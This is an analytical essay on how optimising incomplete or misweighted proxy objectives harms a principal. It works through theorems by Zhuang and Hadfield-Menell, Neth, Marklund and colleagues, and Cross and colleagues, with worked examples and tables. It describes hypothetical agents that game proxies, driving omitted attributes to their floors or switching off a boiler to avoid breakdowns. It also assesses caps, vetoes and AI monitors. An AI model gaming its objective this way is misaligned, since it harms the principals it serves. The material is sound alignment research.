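Next, suppose the proxy is *x* alone but the two attributes have separate budgets, 2^*x* ≤ 10 and 2^*y* ≤ 10. An agent that starts with both at 3 raises happiness to 3.32, which raises value from 6 to 6.32. The agent no longer gains from lowering beauty, because doing so would not free any budget for happiness. It has no reason to protect beauty either, though, and might damage it by accident.

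Increasing a shared budget does not have the same effect. If the budget is 40 instead of 20 and the floor of *y* is −10, the agent gets one more unit of happiness and still drives beauty to −10, so the principal ends up with −4.7 instead of −5.7. Wang and Huang treat limited evaluation and limited resources as separate axioms for the same reason, and they note that an AI's resources are finite at any moment even if they grow over time. The loss in their model is bounded only because the floors are zero.

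The final case keeps the incomplete proxy and the shared budget but raises the floor. If beauty can't fall below 3, an agent that starts with both attributes at 3 raises happiness to 3.58, and value rises from 6 to 6.58. With a floor of 2, happiness ends at 4 and value at 6, the same value as at the start. This principal ends up worse off than before only if the floor is below 2.

The theorem depends heavily on the floor, and this is easy to overlook. The supplement to an early draft of the paper, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), gives compactness as the key criterion in Theorem 2 and doesn't mention the floor in its discussion of the result. The published version lists a sufficiently low floor as a second criterion.

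## How far the theorem reaches

An agent that maximises an incomplete proxy drives every omitted attribute to its floor. Neth accepts this, but thinks that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have the wrong account of when it is bad. He sets out the case against incomplete proxies as a short argument:

1. Maximising the proxy leaves every omitted attribute at its floor.
2. It is bad for every omitted attribute to be at its floor.
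3. Therefore, maximising the proxy is bad.

Theorem 1 establishes the first premise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell support the second with Theorem 2's compactness condition, which Neth argues is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

### Two objections to compactness

The condition is too weak because it doesn't depend on where the floors are. The happiness and beauty example meets the condition. But if both floors are 0 and both attributes start at 2, an agent that maximises happiness alone leaves the principal slightly better off. A principal who rejected this agent because of the theorem would miss that gain.

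The condition is too strong because it excludes every value function that has a lower limit. If value can never fall below −100, for example, then every feasible outcome is worth at least −100, and the feasible outcomes don't fit inside any box because an agent can keep lowering attributes forever without exceeding the budget. But proxies can still fail when value has a lower limit. Neth's example applies the sigmoid function, σ(*v*) = 1/(1 + e^−*v*), to total happiness and beauty. This squeezes value into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how outcomes rank. The best outcome still has both attributes at 3.32, and an agent that maximises happiness still ends up in the corner with no beauty. Neth adds that unbounded value functions cause problems of their own in decisions under uncertainty.

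This second objection defeats the wording of Theorem 2 but not the mechanism behind it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the harmful direction of the theorem separately for each level of value *u*. To show that a low floor brings value down to *u*, they need only the feasible outcomes worth at least *u* to fit inside a box. With the sigmoid, this holds for every *u* between 0 and 1. For example, a floor below about −8.9 brings value below 0.01. The same proof therefore shows that an incomplete proxy can bring this bounded value arbitrarily close to its lower limit.

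It matters more whether each attribute's contribution has its own lower limit. The table compares three value functions for an agent that has the usual budget and maximises only happiness.

| Value to the principal | Best feasible value (floor at 0) | Final value, floor of *y* at 0 | Final value, floor of *y* at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 6.64 | 4.25 | −5.68 |
| σ(*x* + *y*) | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.003 |
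| σ(*x*) + σ(*y*) | 1.93 | 1.49 | 0.99 |

In the middle row, a severe lack of beauty destroys all the value, including the value of happiness. In the last row, the principal can lose only what beauty contributes, so about half of the best value remains however low the floor is. A principal whose values resemble the last row therefore has good reason to worry less about omissions, but boundedness alone is not enough to justify this.

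### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions that take the floors as they are. He calls the weaker one Minimal Balance:

*In every feasible outcome that is best for the principal, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor.*

The agent's final outcome has all the omitted attributes at their floors, so under Minimal Balance it can't be a best outcome, and the shortfall is positive. Neth motivates the condition by imagining the attributes as parties bargaining over a fixed pot. The proxy is like a settlement that suits only the parties present, while a reasonable settlement would leave something for at least one absent party.

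Minimal Balance can fail even when compactness holds. In another of Neth's examples, beauty (*y*) is worth twice as much as happiness (*x*), and a given level of happiness uses eight times as much of the budget as the same level of beauty. Value is *x* + 2*y* and the budget is 8 × 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. With floors of 0, the best outcome for the principal has happiness at 0 and beauty as high as the budget allows, for a value of 7.17. An agent that maximises beauty alone produces this outcome. If the floor of happiness were −1 instead, the best outcome would have happiness at −0.26 and a value of 7.21, but the same agent would lower happiness to −1 and deliver a value of 7.00.

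A positive shortfall is compatible with a gain over the present, so Neth also proposes a stronger condition, Actual Balance:

*At the starting point, some omitted attribute is above its floor, and every feasible outcome with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting point.*

Under this condition the harm is positive. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department may gain by publishing more papers of slightly less significance. But if papers of no significance would leave it worse off than today, however many it published, maximising the count will eventually do harm. Actual Balance also implies Minimal Balance, because the best outcome is at least as good as the starting point.

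In the happiness and beauty example with floors of 0, no feasible outcome without beauty is worth more than 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds when both attributes start at 3, where the harm is 1.75, but not when both start at 2, where the harm is −0.25. Minimal Balance holds in both cases, with the same shortfall of 2.40.

Actual Balance is stricter than necessary when the proxy omits several attributes. In the content-recommendation example, the designer's value falls from 16 to 14.1, yet the condition fails because an outcome with diversity at zero can still be better than the starting point. The other three attributes could each be at 5.8, for a total of 17.3, and the same is true with well-being at zero. But the agent drives both to zero together. Harm follows if every feasible outcome with *all* the omitted attributes at their floors is worse than the starting point, as it is here,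 where no such outcome is worth more than 14.1.

Neither of Neth's conditions implies that the outcome will be arbitrarily bad, because they concern only how outcomes rank, not how much better one is than another. If the happiness and beauty example started from a value of 4.26 with some beauty, Actual Balance would hold and the harm would be about 0.01. Applying the sigmoid to value doesn't change the ranking, so Actual Balance still holds when both attributes start at 3, but the harm shrinks from 1.75 to 0.012. The stronger conclusion of Theorem 2 depends on letting the floor fall as far as necessary, whereas Neth's conditions keep it fixed.

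In return, Neth's approach is more general. Minimal Balance requires only that some outcomes are best, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking, so someone who doubts that value can be measured on a numerical scale can accept both. Both conditions also extend to uncertain outcomes if each number stands for the expected level of an attribute, but the principal's value then can't depend on correlations between attributes.

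### How soon the damage comes

Neth's results, like the theorems, concern only the long run, but Actual Balance also allows value to fall from the first step, because an agent may cut an omitted attribute before it has used up the harmless ways of raising its score.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a numerical example of how much the timing can vary. It compares two flawed proxies for the quality of a system's five possible outputs. The largest gap between proxy reward and true reward is 0.9 for both. One proxy overrates two poor outputs that the system rarely produces at first. As optimisation pressure increases, true reward climbs to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. The other proxy overrates an output that is already common, and true reward falls from the start. A principal who knew only the size of a proxy's worst error could not tell which of these to expect.

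### Catastrophe with bounded rewards

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, reaches a pessimistic conclusion by a different route. The true reward of every outcome is between −1 and 1, so losses are bounded. Outcomes have no attributes, budgets or floors, and the proxy need not omit anything in particular. The designer conveys limited information about the true reward, and the agent maximises a proxy based on that information. The agent is very capable, in that it knows exactly how likely each possible plan is to lead to each outcome.

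They define catastrophe by reference to two baselines. The "contemporary value", *V*₀, is the most that the designer can expect from a plan chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. An untrained robot, for instance, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The "primordial value", *V̄*, is the most the designer can expect from a very capable agent with an objective unrelated to the designer's. Such an agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal, and Marklund and colleagues expect the result to be much worse than the robot on the floor. Performance is catastrophic if its expected reward is below a threshold *V*†, which can be anywhere from slightly above *V̄* up to *V*₀. (The exact lower end is *V̄* + *σ̄*/2, where *σ̄* is the standard deviation of the reward that the unrelated objective produces.)

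A catastrophe in this sense is milder than the word suggests. An agent that deliberately minimised the designer's reward would do far worse than *V̄*. If the threshold is *V*₀, any expected loss relative to the contemporary value counts as a catastrophe, so the word is equivalent to harm. How bad a catastrophe is depends on the threshold and the gap between the baselines.

Their Theorem 1 gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. Let *p* be the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome is easiest to bring about. Writing *q* for *V̄* + *σ̄*/2,

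information in bits ≥ (1/*p*) × *d*

*d* = *V*† log₂(*V*†/*q*) + (1 − *V*†) log₂[(1 − *V*†)/(1 − *q*)]

The factor *d* measures how hard it is to pick out good outcomes when most are bad. The factor 1/*p* arises because the designer does not know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so must allow for many possibilities.

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a simple case in which every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. Suppose also that the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent will pick the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in that group. Since the designer can't predict which group it will be, the proxy must rank a safe outcome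 highest in about half the groups. This takes about 4 bits of information per group (here *q* equals *V̄*, or 0.001), or about 4 million bits in total. A human rater who chooses between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million such choices.

That is a lot of rating, but not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure for an AI that maintains a company's software. They suggest that writing out one possible future of the company's systems might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of such futures. But by their own analysis, the information the designer needs depends on how rare safe futures are, not on how long each one takes to write out. If one in a thousand is safe, ten bits are enough to identify one. The designer would need terabytes only if safe futures were almost unimaginably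 rare.

The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Under this assumption, a designer who reports that one blackout is bad conveys nothing about a blackout that starts one second later. Most methods of teaching an AI what people want rely on generalising from some outcomes to similar ones, so the assumption is a large part of why the designer's task looks hopeless.

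Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation, and their Theorem 2 partly relaxes it. They divide the outcomes into known cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same reward and rewards in different cells remain independent. The bound keeps its form, but *p* is now the probability that the agent could reach at least one outcome in the cell that is easiest to reach. They argue that this need not help much. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in each cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, *p* does not change.

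The argument depends heavily on that last supposition. Suppose the outcomes in the simple case are grouped into cells of a thousand outcomes each. If the outcomes in each cell are attainable together, the designer still needs about 4 million bits. If they are attainable independently, the agent can reach about one cell in a thousand, and the requirement drops to about 4,000 bits. With a cell as broad as "the power stays on all year", a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in it, and the bound would shrink to a few bits. Human values are surely more complex than that, but the theorem does not establish how much more complex they have to be.

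The result answers Neth's objection about bounded value only in part. It shows that a capable agent can do serious damage without unlimited losses or low floors. But it replaces "arbitrarily bad" with "below a threshold", and it holds on average over the objectives a designer might have, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers every incomplete proxy for a given principal. The two models also make nearly opposite assumptions about value. The principal in the happiness and beauty example could write down the true objective in a line, and has trouble only because the proxy omits beauty. Marklund and colleagues' designer has values too irregular for any short description. For a principal with a simple objective, the proof that takes one level of value at a time answers the objection more directly.

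Cross and colleagues also study bounded value, but they define catastrophe more strictly: value must fall to its lowest possible level as optimisation pressure increases. In one of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches. It agrees with its designers about three of the four settings but gives the highest score to the fourth, which causes a crash. They prove that in a bounded, continuous world, any test that tolerates disagreement in even a tiny share of cases will accept some proxy that leads to the worst outcome. They build such a proxy by adding a narrow spike to the true value function at its worst point, and concede that it is "not particularly natural".

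### When omission does no harm

None of this implies that every incomplete proxy is dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is otherwise about catastrophic risks, also says that stronger optimisation need not reduce what the principal values, because the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

An omission is harmless if the agent has no use for the resources behind the omitted attribute and doesn't affect it by accident. The heating manager whose bonus depends on the energy bill can't lower the bill by spoiling the view from the windows, so the owner can safely leave the view out. More generally, if the omitted attributes stay at their starting levels, and the proxy scores the others exactly as the principal would at those levels, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in value (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Proposition 2). Outside forces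 can also keep an omitted attribute from falling to its minimum when the agent lacks the power to push it there, though Neth thinks it unwise to count on this.

The omitted attribute may even rise with the measured one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude this possibility by assuming that lowering any attribute always allows the others to increase. Suppose instead that people can be only so happy in ugly surroundings, so happiness can never exceed beauty by more than one unit. An agent that maximises happiness then has to maintain beauty as well. It stops with happiness at 3.74 and beauty at 2.74, and lowering the minimum allowed for beauty doesn't change this. The resulting value is 6.47, which is close to the best possible 6.64 and better than the 6 it started with.

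For this to work, the link between the attributes has to hold for everything the agent can do, not only in past records. In an ordinary year, an office building whose boiler rarely breaks down is a warm one. A manager who earns a bonus for avoiding breakdowns will therefore service the boiler and keep people comfortable, unless the manager realizes that switching the boiler off also prevents breakdowns. The building would then be cold even though the boiler never broke down.

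## When a wrong proxy amounts to a shifted ideal point

Neth uses an example about happiness and beauty to show what happens when a proxy omits an attribute, but the example also shows what happens when a proxy weights attributes wrongly. In the example, an agent with wrong weights is exactly the agent of delegation theory, whose ideal point lies a fixed distance from the principal's.

### From a wrong weight to a constant offset

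As before, value is *x* + *y*, where *x* is happiness and *y* is beauty. Let the budget be 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ *K*, so that *K* = 20 gives the original example, and let the proxy be

*wx* + (1 − *w*)*y*

The proxy ranks outcomes as the principal does when the weight *w* is 1/2, and it omits beauty when *w* is 1. The following calculation is not in Neth's paper, but it uses only his budget and this proxy.

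Once the agent has spent the whole budget, it can gain happiness only by giving up beauty, at a rate of 2^(*x* − *y*) units of beauty per unit of happiness. The agent accepts any rate up to *w*/(1 − *w*). At *w* = 0.9, it will give up nine units of beauty for one of happiness, but not ten. It stops where the two rates are equal, which together with the budget gives

2^*x* = *wK* and 2^*y* = (1 − *w*)*K*

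The principal's optimum is the same point with *w* = 1/2. Subtracting one from the other gives

displacement of happiness = log₂(2*w*)

displacement of beauty = log₂(2(1 − *w*))

shortfall = log₂[1/(4*w*(1 − *w*))]

The budget *K* has cancelled out, so the agent misses the principal's optimum by the same amount whether it has few resources or many. This holds as long as neither attribute reaches its floor.

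| Weight on happiness | Displacement of happiness | Displacement of beauty | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.26 | −0.32 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 0.58 | −1.00 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | −2.32 | 1.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −5.64 | 4.66 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | −8.97 | 7.97 |

The proxy model matches delegation theory if we treat the level of happiness as the action and have the agent spend the rest of the budget on beauty. The state *s* is the principal's ideal level of happiness, log₂(*K*/2). The agent's ideal level is *s* + *b*, with *b* = log₂(2*w*). If the budget doubles, both ideal levels rise by one and the offset *b* stays the same.

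The delegation model's squared penalty fits less well. For small offsets the shortfall is about 0.7*b*², but at *b* = 0.85 that formula gives 0.5, while the true shortfall is 1.47. As *b* approaches 1, the shortfall grows without limit.

The match also depends on what varies from day to day. Suppose the budget stays at 20 but the right balance changes, so that the principal's value is 0.7*x* + 0.3*y* on some days and 0.3*x* + 0.7*y* on others. The principal's ideal level of happiness is then 3.81 or 2.58. An agent whose proxy always gives the two equal weight produces 3.32 every day, which is 0.49 too low on some days and 0.74 too high on others. Its ideal point doesn't change with the state, so the principal might as well have imposed a fixed action.

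### A small weight and no weight

When *w* reaches 1, the agent accepts any rate of exchange, however high, and beauty falls to its floor. The shortfall then depends on the floor and on *K*. The table below gives the shortfall when the floors are at 0.

| Budget *K* | *w* = 0.9 | *w* = 0.99 | *w* = 1 (beauty omitted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.47 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 80 | 1.47 | 4.34 | 4.34 |
| 320 | 1.47 | 4.66 | 6.33 |
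| 1,280 | 1.47 | 4.66 | 8.32 |

With a budget below 100, an agent that gives beauty a weight of 0.01 and an agent that gives it no weight both drive it to the floor. A principal who had watched them only at small budgets could not tell them apart. Above 100, the first agent's shortfall stops growing, while the second's grows by about one unit each time the budget doubles.

The shortfall grows because each doubling raises the best feasible value by two units but raises the value that the second agent delivers by about one. The outcome still improves with each doubling, whereas lowering the floor makes it worse.

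Measuring only happiness would be misleading here, because the displacement in beauty keeps growing. The budget runs out before even an agent that ignores beauty can exceed the principal's ideal level of happiness by more than one unit. A principal who recorded only happiness would therefore see a small, stable offset and conclude that the agent was safe to use with a larger budget.

### The shape of the budget

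The offset is constant in this example because the rate of exchange, 2^(*x* − *y*), depends only on the difference between the two attributes. With other budgets, the offset can vary.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a budget on the sum of squares for their content-recommendation system. With two attributes and the budget *x*² + *y*² ≤ *K*, the rate of exchange is the ratio of the attributes, *x*/*y*. An agent with *w* = 0.9 stops when happiness is nine times beauty, whatever *K* is. At *K* = 100, it chooses 9.94 units of happiness and 1.10 of beauty, while the principal would choose 7.07 of each. The shortfall is 3.10. At *K* = 400, all these amounts double, as does the displacement, because they grow with the square root of the budget.

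Delegation theory can accommodate this if the offset varies with the state. The delegation paper *Random Cap* (2026) calls constant bias an economically restrictive assumption and suggests an offset of *b*₀ + *b*₁*s* as a natural first extension. The agent with *w* = 0.9 fits this form with *b*₀ = 0 and *b*₁ = 0.41, because it always wants 41% more happiness than the principal does.

Under this budget, omitting beauty from the proxy is only somewhat worse than giving it a small weight. At every *K*, the agent with *w* = 0.9 loses 22% of the best feasible value, and an agent that ignores beauty loses 29%. As in the content-recommendation system, neither agent has any reason to push beauty below zero.

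If the rate of exchange stays constant as the agent trades, a small error in the proxy can have no effect or an enormous one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three situations: an ordinary one with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward. The agent can reach the goal only from the stepping stone, and it returns to the ordinary situation after one step at the goal.

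Suppose the goal is worth 20 and leaving the ordinary situation takes 15 steps on average. The best plan is to keep cycling back to the goal, which earns an average of 1.12 per step. If the designer gives the stepping stone a positive reward because it leads to the goal, the agent still behaves exactly as the designer wants as long as that reward is no more than 1.25. Above 1.25, the agent stays on the stepping stone forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average possible. If leaving the ordinary situation takes 100 steps, the threshold falls to about 0.2.

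The possible ways of dividing time among the three situations form a triangle, and the agent's optimum is always at a corner. Changing the proxy slightly either leaves the agent at the same corner or moves it to another. A fixed offset can't describe this agent, because its displacement is either zero or the full length of a side.

### A line of ideal points

So far the attributes have competed for resources, and the principal has always wanted more of each. Suppose instead that the owner of the office building wants 21 °C and 45% humidity, and separate machines control the two. Writing *x* for temperature and *y* for humidity, let the owner's value be

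−(*x* − 21)² − (*y* − 45)²

If the manager's bonus depends only on the first term, every outcome at 21 °C is equally good for the manager, whatever the humidity. The manager therefore has a line of ideal points that includes the owner's ideal point, so there is no single offset to measure.

In this case, a wrong weight does no damage unless it is zero. If the bonus depends even slightly on humidity, the manager's ideal point is still 21 °C and 45%. If the weight on humidity is zero, the humidity depends on something outside the proxy, such as where the previous manager left the dial. In the happiness and beauty example, by contrast, the damage grew steadily as the weight on beauty shrank.

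Neth suggests handling this indifference by judging a proxy by the worst of the outcomes it ranks highest, or by assigning probabilities to them. The model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* breaks ties by taking whichever tied option comes first in a fixed list. Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic only if every method of optimising it leads to disaster, so every outcome that a catastrophic proxy ranks highest must be bad. The manager's bonus isn't catastrophic in this sense, since one of the outcomes it ranks highest is exactly what the owner wants.

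But even a slight additional consideration can determine the humidity the manager chooses. Suppose keeping the humidifier filled is a small chore that lowers the manager's payoff by 0.1 for each percentage point of humidity. A manager with no bonus for humidity then lets it fall as low as it will go, and would do the same if the chore lowered the payoff by a tenth as much. If the bonus includes the humidity term with a weight of only 0.01, the manager lets humidity fall only five points below the owner's ideal. This offset is again constant and doesn't depend on how dry the building could get.

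### Proxies that include every attribute

Cross and colleagues define a "tradeoff proxy" as one that includes every attribute but may trade them off wrongly. The weighted proxies for happiness and beauty are simple examples. They prove that such a proxy can bring value as low as any point on the Pareto frontier. For any point there, they construct a proxy that rises with every attribute and has its only maximum at that point.

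A simple construction is enough for happiness and beauty. With *K* = 20 and floors at 0, the worst points on the frontier are the two corners, each worth 4.25, and the agent goes to one of them if happiness has a weight of 0.95 or more. If the floor of beauty is −10, the corner where beauty is at its floor is worth −5.68, and the agent goes there if beauty has less than about 1/20,000 of the total weight.

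So for any floor, some tradeoff proxy will take the agent down to it. But with fixed weights, lowering the floor past some point has no further effect, whereas it always has an effect when the proxy omits beauty.

A tradeoff proxy also never makes the agent waste resources, because its best outcome is always on the frontier. It therefore cannot lead to the worst feasible outcome in the happiness and beauty example, where both attributes are zero. Cross and colleagues prove that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst outcome only if no other outcome is better or worse than it in every respect. They describe feasible sets with such a point as "possible, but not terribly natural". Other feasible sets make every tradeoff proxy safe. For example, if happiness and beauty had separate budgets, the frontier would be a single point, and every tradeoff proxy would lead to it.

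Bad trade-offs occur in practice. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to training language models with rewards, describes a reward that added up several components, including the correctness of the answer. The model collected the easy points and neglected correctness. Correctness was part of the reward, but points from the other components could make up for losing it.

### Proxies that agree almost everywhere

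Cross and colleagues also study proxies that match the principal's values on nearly every outcome. Their simplest result assumes finitely many outcomes, each valued between 0 and 1. Before using an agent, the designers check on how many outcomes its values differ from theirs. If the designers rate no outcome a perfect 1, a check that tolerates even one disagreement will accept some catastrophic proxy. If they rate some outcomes perfect, and their values take at least three levels, a catastrophic proxy must disagree about all the perfect outcomes and at least one more, so the check can safely tolerate more disagreements when more outcomes are rated perfect.

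Their railway example has two trains approaching a junction with two switches.

| Setting of the switches | Value to the designers | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

It would be hard to tell how bad this proxy is from a weak optimiser's results. One method that Cross and colleagues describe starts with a probability for each setting, multiplies it by e^(*k* × agent value), where *k* is the optimisation pressure, and rescales. This shifts probability towards settings with higher agent value. If all four settings are equally likely at first, the designers' expected value is 0.50. It falls only to 0.49 at *k* = 1, then to 0.26 at *k* = 10 and 0.01 at *k* = 50, where a crash is 99% likely.

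Adding switches makes the check much harder to pass. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, and a disagreement at just one of them could be enough to fail it.

No such check is strict enough in a continuous world. Cross and colleagues prove this using a narrow spike, which also illustrates why sampling is a weak test. If the spike covers a thousandth of the possible outcomes, a check of 100 outcomes chosen at random will miss it about 90% of the time. Designers who knew the worst outcome could check it directly, but this would only rule out a proxy that leads exactly there, not proxies that lead to outcomes almost as bad.

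An offset model measures misalignment by the distance between two ideal points, whereas these checks measure how much two objectives differ across all outcomes. A high rate of agreement isn't evidence of a small offset, as the railway example illustrates.

These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that they are likely. Cross and colleagues expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned when the check is strict. Estimating the danger would require a probability for each proxy. One could assign higher probabilities to simpler proxies, but Cross and colleagues point out that the estimate could then be almost anything, depending on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

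The happiness and beauty example shows how much the probabilities matter. If the floors are low enough, the shortfall can grow without limit as the weight on happiness approaches 0 or 1. But if every weight between 0 and 1 were equally likely, the average shortfall would be only 0.89, and the chance of a shortfall above 4.66 would be 2%.

The choice of benchmark also matters. Cross and colleagues use the lowest possible value, which is what a malicious agent would aim for. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that this is the wrong benchmark for agents that do damage as a by-product. They instead measure how far an agent lowers value from what people would have without it towards what they would get from a world unrelated to their preferences.

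They illustrate this with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. For a designer who is terrified of spiders, the worst possible city is one where every building looks like a giant spider. A landscape of random blocks would be far better, but the designer would still lose everything they had built. So a proxy can be catastrophic without leading anywhere near the worst outcome. Cross and colleagues' results on partial catastrophes, where value only has to fall to some chosen level, come closer to describing this kind of catastrophe.

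### Widening the agent's options

If an agent settles on a single outcome, the distance between that outcome and the principal's optimum can be treated as a shift in the agent's ideal point. Either model can then describe the agent's behavior as long as its options stay the same. The models' predictions differ when the options change.

Bergemann and colleagues specify each AI's preferences separately from the actions it can take, so an AI can gain new actions while its offset stays the same. They allow more capable AIs to have larger offsets, but as a pattern across different systems, not as a change in one system as it gains options. The misweighted proxy for happiness and beauty justifies this separation when the budget is exponential. With a sum-of-squares budget, or with beauty omitted and a low floor, an unchanged objective produces a larger displacement as the agent's options widen.

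To find out which model applies, a principal could keep the agent's objective fixed, give the agent more resources or freedom, and measure the displacement again in every attribute that matters. The results can mislead in either direction. With floors at 0, the agent that gives beauty a weight of 0.01 falls further below the principal's ideal level of beauty as the budget grows from 20 to 100, and then no further. The agent that receives a reward of 2 for the stepping stone does exactly what its designer wants while it cannot stay there, but once it can stay, it never reaches the goal again.

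## Which safeguards work against an offset and which against an omission

A principal often has to choose safeguards before knowing which model fits the agent. Caps, corrective rewards and better-informed agents help against a constant offset, but they help much less against an omission unless the principal can observe what the proxy leaves out.

### Caps

If the agent's ideal point is offset from the principal's, a cap that the principal sets too high does limited harm. The agent stops at its own ideal point anyway, so the loss is at most *b*², the loss under full discretion.

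We can test a cap against an omission with the happiness and beauty example again, using a budget of 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20 and an agent that maximises *x* alone. Both attributes start at 3, which uses 16 of the 20 units. We assume the agent spends the unused budget first and then lowers beauty only as much as it needs to.

| Cap on happiness | Final beauty | Final value | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
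| 3.32 | 3 | 6.32 | +0.32 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | +0.58 |
| 3.8 | 2.60 | 6.40 | +0.40 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 | −1.10 |
| None (happiness reaches 4.25) | 0 | 4.25 | −1.75 |

The best cap is 3.58, because above that level the spare budget has run out and any further gain reduces beauty. With a cap above 4, the principal would do better not to use the agent.

A principal who sees only happiness can't find the right cap. If both attributes start at 2, the best cap is 4, which gains nothing in the table. If happiness starts at 1 and beauty at 4, the best cap is 3.32, because the principal has so much beauty that trading some of it away is a gain. The proxy and the budget are the same in all three cases, and only the starting level of beauty changes the best cap.

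Even a badly set cap can prevent the worst losses. With a floor of −10 for beauty and no cap, value falls to −5.68. A cap of 4.3 lowers happiness by only 0.02 units, but value then falls no further than 2.57, however low the floor is. This holds only if the agent wastes nothing, since a wasteful agent could damage beauty without gaining any happiness from it.

The owner of the office building could cap the second manager's bonus by paying nothing for savings beyond 15% of the energy bill. The cap works well if 15% of the bill was waste, but if only 5% was, the manager saves the other 10% by making the building less comfortable.

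### Corrective rewards

To design a reward that cancels an offset, a designer needs to know only the offset's size. If the agent's objective omits beauty, a fixed penalty per unit of happiness either changes nothing or makes the agent minimise happiness instead. A reward of −(*x* − 3.58)², where *x* is the amount of happiness, works better because the agent then stops at exactly 3.58 units.

But this agent still places no value on beauty. If the budget later shrinks from 20 to 14, the agent keeps happiness at 3.58 and cuts only beauty, from 3 to 1. Value drops to 4.58, although the best feasible value is 5.61. An agent with a constant offset and the right corrective reward would have reduced happiness to the level the principal wanted, because its ideal point already moved with the budget.

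To get the same response from an agent that ignores beauty, the designer has to reward beauty, which requires measuring it. With a fixed wage, the designer doesn't need to measure beauty, but this works only if the agent will do some work without a bonus.

### Advice, vetoes and monitors

When a principal keeps the final decision, an agent with an offset gives vague advice, and the principal decides less well as a result. An agent that always wants a higher action gives even worse advice. It sends whatever message leads to the highest action, so the principal learns nothing about the state. In the standard delegation model, the principal then loses 1/12, or 0.083, compared with 0.031 when the agent has an offset of 0.1.

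Dessein found that when the agent has an offset, keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than giving the agent full discretion. A veto can help against an omission, depending on what the principal can see and when. Suppose happiness and beauty again start at 3 and the principal can observe both. If the agent makes a single final proposal, it will be 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty. That is worth 6, the same as the starting point, so the principal has no reason to refuse and gains nothing. If the principal can veto each small step, the agent gets no further than 3.58 units of happiness, and value ends at 6.58. A principal who sees only happiness approves every step and ends up with 4.25.

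A second AI could do the checking. Bergemann and colleagues consider two weaker powers for their monitor besides setting the other AI's reward. It could approve the AI or replace it with a fixed action, or it could limit the actions the AI may take. In one of their examples, the monitor has an offset of 0.1, and the AI has an offset of 0.3 with some probability and otherwise none. Their formulas give the following losses for the principal:

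| Probability that the AI has an offset | Approve or replace | Limit actions | Set the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 20% | 0.0180 | 0.0148 | 0.0100 |

A monitor with more power corrects a misaligned AI more precisely, but it also pulls an aligned AI towards the monitor's own preferences. The principal should therefore give the monitor more power only when misalignment is common enough.

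When the monitor controls rewards, the principal loses 0.01 at every probability because the monitor's own offset is constant. A monitor that shares the AI's omission does not limit the loss in this way. It would approve every trade of beauty for happiness, and if it set the rewards, it would encourage more of them.

### More capable agents

Let *R* be the width of the range of possible states, with every state in it equally likely. A fixed action in the middle loses *R*²/12 on average and full discretion loses *b*², so

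gain from delegating = *R*²/12 − *b*²

If an owner's ideal temperature varies over 10 degrees and the manager's offset is one degree, the gain from delegating is 7.3 squared degrees. If the ideal temperature varies over 20 degrees, the gain is 32.3. An agent with a constant offset is therefore more useful when the principal knows less about the ideal temperature.

With an omission, the principal has to ask what the agent has become better at. In the happiness and beauty example, a larger budget raises the final value. But if the agent learns to push beauty down to −5 instead of 0, the harm from the starting point in the table rises from 1.75 to 6.68. Similarly, a heating manager with better weather forecasts benefits the owner by wasting less fuel, but one who gains control of the frost protection can save a little more by letting the pipes freeze.

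### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose several remedies. The simplest, based on their Proposition 2, is to make the agent keep every omitted attribute at its starting level. In the example, this gives 6.58, the same result as the best cap in the table, but the principal doesn't have to work out where to set the cap.

The rule prevents harm but can leave a large shortfall, because it preserves the starting level even when that level is bad. If both attributes start at 2, beauty stays at 2, happiness rises to 4, and the final value of 6 is 0.64 below the best feasible value.

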